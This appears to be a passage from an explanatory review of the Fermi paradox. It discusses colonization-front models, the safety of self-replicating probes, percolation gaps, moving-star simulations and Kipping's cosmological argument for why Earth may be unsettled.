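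Short lifetimes remain a popular explanation for the absence of contact. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, suppose that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like planets and that each produces one technological civilization during about 5 billion years of habitability. For no more than one to exist at a time on average, civilizations must last no longer than about 5,000 years. They infer this upper limit from the absence of contact, so it is not independent evidence that civilizations die young. Their formula also leaves out colonies, which might outlive the home world.

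Colonies make extinction much less likely. Wright and colleagues argue that a self-sufficient settlement on another planet protects a species from any disaster confined to its home world, and settlements around other stars protect it from the loss of its home system. Expansion can continue as long as colonies die less often than they send out successful ships.

Each colony would also have to decide separately to stop expanding. Messages between distant stars take longer than a human lifetime, so no government could impose a policy on all the colonies, and their cultures would drift apart. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying a story that is plausible for one culture to every culture of every species, and they count Newman and Sagan's early end to colonizing as an example. Hart had made the same objection to social explanations in general. If there are a million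 civilizations and only one in 100,000 keeps expanding, ten will still be expanding. At 0.01 percent growth, any of them could cross the Galaxy in 1.3 billion years.

Hanson, an economist, thinks the exceptions would also come to dominate the frontier. He assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that colonies make their own decisions, and that an empty world belongs to whoever arrives first. Under these assumptions, colonists who wait until their planet is full lose the next one to those who leave earlier. If their descendants behave the same way, the frontier will eventually consist of colonists who advance at the highest average speed they can sustain.

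In the world-by-world estimate, a colony that grows at 0.01 percent a year and sends out a ship when it has 100,000 people waits 23,000 years instead of 138,000, and the front moves six times as fast. It is unknown whether so few people could build a starship, but selection would favour whoever managed with the fewest. Hanson's result needs a long expansion and enough variety among the colonists, and he does not regard his assumptions as the only reasonable ones. If those assumptions hold, a majority of slow growers is not enough to keep the front slow.

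### Would anyone build the probes?

Tipler's probes would not have to wait for a population to grow, but Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilization would build them. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, explains their fear that a copying error could produce a probe that reproduced without limit. Its descendants might destroy the civilization that built the original probe, or turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. Ellery attributes to them a calculation that 150 generations of unchecked copying would produce about 10⁴⁷ probes, which would then cannibalize one another.

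Others had similar worries. Like Preuss and Bolin, the physicist Gregory Benford wrote to *Physics Today*, warning that cosmic rays would steadily corrupt the machines' instructions. He expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home, so thousands of explored regions could exist in the Galaxy with little overlap. Jones and his colleague Barham Smith agreed with Tipler that humanity may be the first technological species, but they thought the machines sounded "very silly". They asked why any product of Darwinian evolution would give the Galaxy to machines when it could go there itself.

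Tipler had anticipated the danger in his original paper. He argued that engineers, unlike natural selection, have foresight and could design a probe so that a faulty copy would not work at all. Wiley suggests that a checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from the instructions, and it changes if an error alters them. He points out that computers already copy and refresh huge amounts of data with almost no undetected errors.

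Wiley also compares runaway probes to cancer. Probes would have to replicate about 100 billion times to visit every star, whereas the cells of a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. He infers that, even without better engineering, the risk for the whole Galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer. This assumes that copying a probe is no more likely to go dangerously wrong than copying a cell, and nobody knows whether that is true of a machine that has to rebuild a factory from asteroid rock. A faulty probe might also be light years from anything able to stop it, whereas a body can detect and kill many abnormal cells.

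Wiley answers that advanced probes would be at least as intelligent as people and would recognize defective offspring. He accuses the sceptics of "biological bias", which means imagining even very advanced machines as less capable than humans. He argues that anyone who would trust a group of wise humans to explore the Galaxy without becoming a plague should also trust such probes. Intelligence would help the probes find errors, but it would also allow them to reconsider their instructions, which is a different risk from the copying errors that worried Sagan and Newman.

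Chyba and Hand objected in 2005 that some probes might evolve into predators and stop the others from spreading. Wiley replies that the predators could rarely catch the original probes, because those spread outward in all directions at full speed, and a predator that appears later has to stop and copy itself just as they do.

The appeal to prudence also has to allow for exceptions. Wiley estimates how many probes should have reached the solar system by multiplying the number of societies that have ever existed (including colonies), the fraction that launch probes, the number of missions each of those sends, and the fraction of the Galaxy each mission covers. His inputs give between 100 and 100 billion probes. Even with his lowest values for the other inputs, the expected number falls below one only if fewer than one society in 1,000 launches probes. The more destructive a runaway probe would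 be, the more universal prudence must have been, since probes from a single careless civilization could have consumed the Earth long ago.

Ellery argues that building self-replicating probes is rational for a civilization that wants knowledge or early warning of rivals. Error-correcting codes would prevent harmful mutations, and a built-in limit on the number of generations, like the limit on human cell division, would stop runaway copying. But a generation limit alone would not be enough. Tipler's faster probes, hopping five light years at a time, would need about 20,000 generations to cross the Galaxy. A limit low enough to rule out Sagan and Newman's 150 generations of unchecked copying would stop these probes within 750 light years of home. Designers who wanted to explore the whole Galaxy would have to rely on error correction, or on a rule against making more than a few copies at each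 star.

Ellery also argues that models of population pressure, including Newman and Sagan's, do not apply to probes. A planetary system contains far more material than a probe needs to copy itself, so a probe has no reason to wait until the system is full. It can leave as soon as the copy is ready and head for an unexplored star instead of wandering at random. A low birth rate or a high carrying capacity would not slow it down.

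## How do later models change the picture?

According to the diffusion model, Earth may be uncolonized because the colonization front has not arrived yet. Later researchers proposed that the front might instead have stopped short of the Sun, or passed by and left a gap around it. A slow front reaches everywhere if colonization continues long enough, but some gaps might never fill.

### Landis's percolation model

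The idea of gaps comes from percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through a porous material. The liquid gets all the way through if enough of the pores connect, and otherwise stops a short way in. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox: An Approach Based on Percolation Theory*, treated star systems as the pores and colonists as the liquid.

Landis assumed that starships have a maximum range, so a colony can settle only the nearest suitable stars. He expected each colony to develop its own culture, so some would found further colonies and others would not. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge had argued in 1984, based on a computer simulation, that such cultural drift could limit colonization. Landis represented this variation with a single number, $P$, the probability that a new colony becomes a colonizer. Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local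 Solar neighborhood*, explains that in Landis's model colonizers settle every star in range, non-colonizers settle none, and no colony ever changes type.

The outcome depends on $P$ and on how many stars lie in range. Landis counted five single, roughly Sun-like stars within 30 light years of the Sun. His example used a cubic lattice, where every system has six neighbours.

A rough calculation shows why there is a critical value of $P$. One of a colony's six neighbours is its parent, which leaves five stars to settle. On average, $5P$ of the new colonies become colonizers, and expansion can continue only if that number is greater than one, so $P$ must be above 0.2. The true threshold on a cubic lattice is higher, about 0.312, because several routes lead to the same star and a colony's neighbours are often already settled. Expansion can continue without limit above this threshold, but below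 it expansion always dies out, with the last colonizers enclosed by a shell of non-colonizers.

Even then, it leaves gaps, because a star stays empty if all six of its neighbours are non-colonizers. Landis chose $P = 1/3$ for his example, which makes the chance of this $(2/3)^6$, or about 9 percent. Larger groups of non-colonizers can seal off larger regions, and the empty regions can be any size close to the critical probability.

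Landis kept Newman and Sagan's picture of colonists spreading locally from star to star, but he did not need slow population growth. He also had a better answer to Hart's demand for a universal explanation, because in his example Earth can be empty even though a third of all colonies go on expanding. The model is still vulnerable to a different kind of exception, because $P$, the probability that a colony goes on expanding, would have to be low for every species. If one species had $P = 0.9$, only one star in a million would have six non-colonizing neighbours.

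### Looking for the gaps

Hair and Hedman (2012), in *Spatial dispersion of interstellar civilizations*, tested the slow front and the gaps. They also used a cubic lattice, but they let ships travel diagonally, so a system could have up to 26 neighbours. They gave each colony a new chance every 1,000 years to found another. With ships limited to 1 percent of the speed of light, the colonists most inclined to emigrate spread about 500 light years in 250,000 years, according to *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012), a Centauri Dreams blog post that quotes the paper at length. At that rate they would cross the Galaxy in about 50 million years.

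Large gaps appeared at first, but the colonists filled most of them. The largest gap remaining in any of several runs was about 30 light years across. Hair and Hedman thought it very unlikely that humans could live in such a small gap without noticing nearby colonists, because people have been broadcasting for a century and listening since 1960.

This last step is weak because the nearest colonists might be 15 light years away, and Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, estimate that stray radio signals like Earth's would be detectable from at most a few light years away. But the shrinking gaps are still a problem for Landis. They shrink because a colony that declines to expand in one millennium may expand in the next, whereas Landis's colonies get only one chance.

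Cartin replaced the lattice with the actual positions of 5,481 star systems within 40 parsecs of the Sun. In his version, $p$ is the probability that colonists settle a given system at all. He then asked how many systems connect to the Sun for ships of a given range.

| Range of ships | Systems connected to the Sun if $p$ = 1 | Lowest $p$ at which colonists reach the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 2 parsecs | 91 | 0.39 |
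| 3 parsecs | 2,111 | 0.146 |
| 4 parsecs | 5,138 | 0.088 |

Cartin found a more striking gap when he kept only single stars brighter than red dwarfs. Ships with a range of 4.2 parsecs could connect 922 of these stars into one network, but the Sun would belong to a separate group of eight. With a range of 4.3 parsecs, the two groups would merge. He suggested that the solar system may lie in "a galactic cul-de-sac".

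Cartin's calculation for all stars probably exaggerates the gaps, because astronomers have missed many of the dimmer stars. His sample contains about 0.02 systems per cubic parsec, while the measured density near the Sun is about 0.08 stars per cubic parsec. Counting double and triple stars as one system explains only part of the difference. Because of the missing stars, Cartin regarded the brighter sample as more reliable. He also pointed out that if $p$ is only one third, colonists might miss the solar system by chance however far their ships can travel. But this follows almost directly from his assumption that each system has a single fixed chance of settlement, no matter how many neighbours could send a ship.

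### Colonies that change their minds

Wiley objected that colonies would not keep one policy forever. He started with a run of Landis's model that had stalled because non-colonizers enclosed all the colonizers. This can happen by chance even at $P = 1/3$, just above the threshold. He then made two changes, first separately and then together.

In one version, colonies die after a fixed time. When a colony in the shell dies, a trapped colonizer can settle the empty system and resume expansion. If colonies die too quickly, the whole civilization disappears, but above a certain colony lifetime it can eventually reach every star. In the other version, each colony has a 1 percent chance per time step of switching between colonizing and not colonizing. A non-colonizer at the edge eventually switches and starts a new wave of colonization. Given enough time, any nonzero chance of switching will fill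 every gap. Combining the two changes fills the gaps faster than either alone.

Landis expected refinements to his model to still leave some regions unvisited. Wiley's simulations show that this depends on whether each colony's decision to colonize or not is permanent. Newman and Sagan similarly assumed that old civilizations would lose interest in colonizing and never regain it. An unvisited region could still last a long time if colonies rarely changed their decisions, but it would have to last for a substantial part of the Galaxy's history.

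### Moving stars

Almost all these simulations keep the stars still. Real stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, or one parsec every 33,000 years. At that speed, a star would take about 3,300 years to cover the tenth of a parsec that separates Cartin's cul-de-sac from the main network.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included these motions in a model of the front. Each settled system sends a ship to the unsettled system it can reach soonest, and must wait before launching another. Only a fraction $f$ of systems can be settled. The rest might lack suitable planets, or have native life that makes settlement impractical or wrong. They called this scarcity of good worlds the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which colonists reach a habitable planet and find that they cannot live there.

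How far a settlement's ships can take it depends on

$$\eta = f\rho\, d_p^3$$

where ρ is the density of star systems and $d_p$ is the range of the ships. To find the threshold, they scattered up to 10,000 points at random in a box and counted how many could be reached from each. Nearly all the points joined into one network once η exceeded about 0.88, the density at which a system's fourth-nearest neighbour is, on average, just within range. With the density of stars near the Sun, ships would need a range of about 7 light years if every system were settleable, and about 16 light years if only one in ten were.

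Above the threshold, the front speed depends mainly on the ships and the pauses between launches. Below it, with stationary stars, the front would stall as it does in Landis's model. But because the stars move, new systems keep coming into range. The average wait is

$$T_c = \frac{1}{\pi f\rho\, v_s\, d_p^2}$$

where $v_s$ is the average speed of the stars. With a range of 10 light years and one system in ten settleable, a new target arrives about every 140,000 years.

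When settleable systems are this sparse, stars carry the front faster than ships do. The fastest stars move at about 100 kilometres per second, roughly three times the average. A settlement on one of them moves ahead of the others and colonizes systems as it passes, leaving a cone of settled systems behind it. At that speed, the front crosses 100,000 light years in about 300 million years, which is an upper limit on the crossing time however slow the ships are. The model gives a crossing time of roughly 30 million years if every system is settleable and ships travel at 1 percent of the speed of light, with a range of 10 light years and a new launch every century.

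The colonization front in Newman and Sagan's 1978 example moves at 1.3 kilometres per second, about 77 times slower than the front carried by the fastest stars and slower even than ordinary stars. In the 2.4 million years the front takes to get from one world to the next, a star moving at 30 kilometres per second travels about 74 parsecs, which is farther than the nearest civilization in their example. Most settled stars would miss the Sun, but they would spread colonies much faster than the diffusion equation predicts.

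Slow population growth does not justify the diffusion model's slow colonization. The number of settled systems has to double only about 36 times to go from one to 100 billion, so Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculated that the Galaxy would have had time to fill unless each settlement waited about 270 million years between launches. A colony that took that long to grow from 10,000 people to 10 billion would have a growth rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, roughly 2,000 times lower than the rate in Newman and Sagan's example.

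The 300-million-year figure is only a rough estimate, because the model treats stars like molecules in a gas and leaves out their orbits around the Galaxy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues expect differences in stars' orbital speeds to mix settlements more widely and make colonization faster. More importantly, settlements must found new ones faster than they die, because otherwise the front will die out despite the motion of the stars.

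Haqq-Misra and Fauchez (2022), in *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox*, calculated that colonists could settle the whole Galaxy in 2 billion years if they waited for other stars to come close. They would never have to travel more than 0.22 light years, about a twentieth of the distance to the nearest star today. The calculation assumes that every star that comes close is unsettled.

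Haqq-Misra and Fauchez agree with Newman and Sagan that a civilization cannot keep expanding to accommodate a growing population. But they disagree that long-lived civilizations would lose interest in new territory, because those civilizations might survive by moving. A star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years, while a K dwarf, which is somewhat smaller and cooler, lasts 17 to 70 billion. Colonists might therefore settle all the K dwarfs and ignore the Sun. This would require a range of 1.7 light-years. At that range, a settled K dwarf would come within reach of the Sun about once every 2 million years, and its inhabitants would have to pass up the Sun each time.

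### An inhabited galaxy with empty regions

If settlements die, the Galaxy need not be full even after the front has crossed it. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues described the balance between new settlements and dying ones with the equation

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \frac{X(1-X)}{T_l} - \frac{X}{T_s}$$

Here $X$ is the fraction of settleable systems that have a settlement, $T_l$ is the average time between launches, including any wait for a target, and $T_s$ is the average lifetime of a settlement. The first term is the logistic law that Newman and Sagan used for the population of one world, applied here to worlds in a galaxy. The second term removes dead settlements, which are counted as dead once they can no longer launch ships, whether because of extinction, exhausted resources or a permanent change of culture.

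Setting the rate of change to zero gives

$$X = 1 - \frac{T_l}{T_s}$$

If settlements last a million years and launch a ship every 500,000 years, half the settleable systems are occupied at any time. If they launch every 10,000 years, 99 percent are occupied. If most settlements die out before they can launch a ship, the whole civilization eventually disappears.

Earth could then be one of the systems that happen to be empty. In one of the model's examples, where 3 percent of systems are settleable and settlements last a million years, Earth has roughly a 10 percent chance of having gone at least the past million years without a settlement.

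The simulations also produced empty regions that the equation does not predict. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years but needed an average of 210,000 years to launch a ship, so they should all have died out. Clusters survived where several settleable systems happened to lie close together, because when one settlement died, a neighbour resettled its world. Large empty regions surrounded these clusters. In a run with a few such persistent clusters, a system had about an 89 percent chance of going a million years without being settled.

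This explains gaps better than permanent non-colonizers do, because it allows for both moving stars and dying colonies. It is less convincing over longer periods. If a system has a 10 percent chance of escaping settlement in each million years, and each period is independent, its chance of escaping for 10 million years is one in 10 billion. Even with an 89 percent chance per million years, its chance of escaping for 100 million years is about one in 100,000. Systems in a persistent empty region would have a better chance, but the Sun would have to stay in such a region, or return to others like it, while the stars around it changed.

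Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues reply that Earth may have had settlers long ago. This is consistent with Fact A, which concerns only the present. They think a 10,000-year settlement 4 billion years ago would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks. They chose a million years as the limit because their simulations covered about that much time, and they call for further work on how long the evidence would last. Settlements that survive for a million years, as in their first example, would presumably be harder to erase than one that lasted 10,000.

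### Simpler models and missing evidence

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, is wary of these more elaborate models. He traces the idea that Earth lies in an empty region back to Sagan and Newman's diffusion model, and observes that researchers can reconcile Fact A with a populated galaxy by adding enough parameters. His own model has only three: how often a galaxy launches something that spreads by itself, how fast the launched object travels, and when the first launches become possible. He also includes the expansion of the universe, which makes distant galaxies harder to reach.

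If such launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the resulting fronts moved at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled more than 99.9 percent of the universe by now, even with only about one launch per 10¹⁶ stars. That is one launch for every 100,000 galaxies of 100 billion stars. An explanation for the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth might therefore have to cover many galaxies as well as our own.

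But Kipping gets this result by leaving out pauses, gaps and extinction, the processes that the other models disagree about. The result is a strong argument against relentless self-replicating probes but a much weaker one against living settlers. Kipping distinguishes the two, since a shortage of habitable planets would probably hinder machines less.

It is also harder to rule out alien probes in the solar system than a colony on Earth, because a small, inactive probe in the asteroid belt could easily have escaped notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could spread in less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. If even one old civilization within reach had sent them, some should be in or near the solar system. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look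 for alien technology, rejects Hart's and Tipler's conclusion that humans are alone, because astronomers have barely begun to search for such objects.
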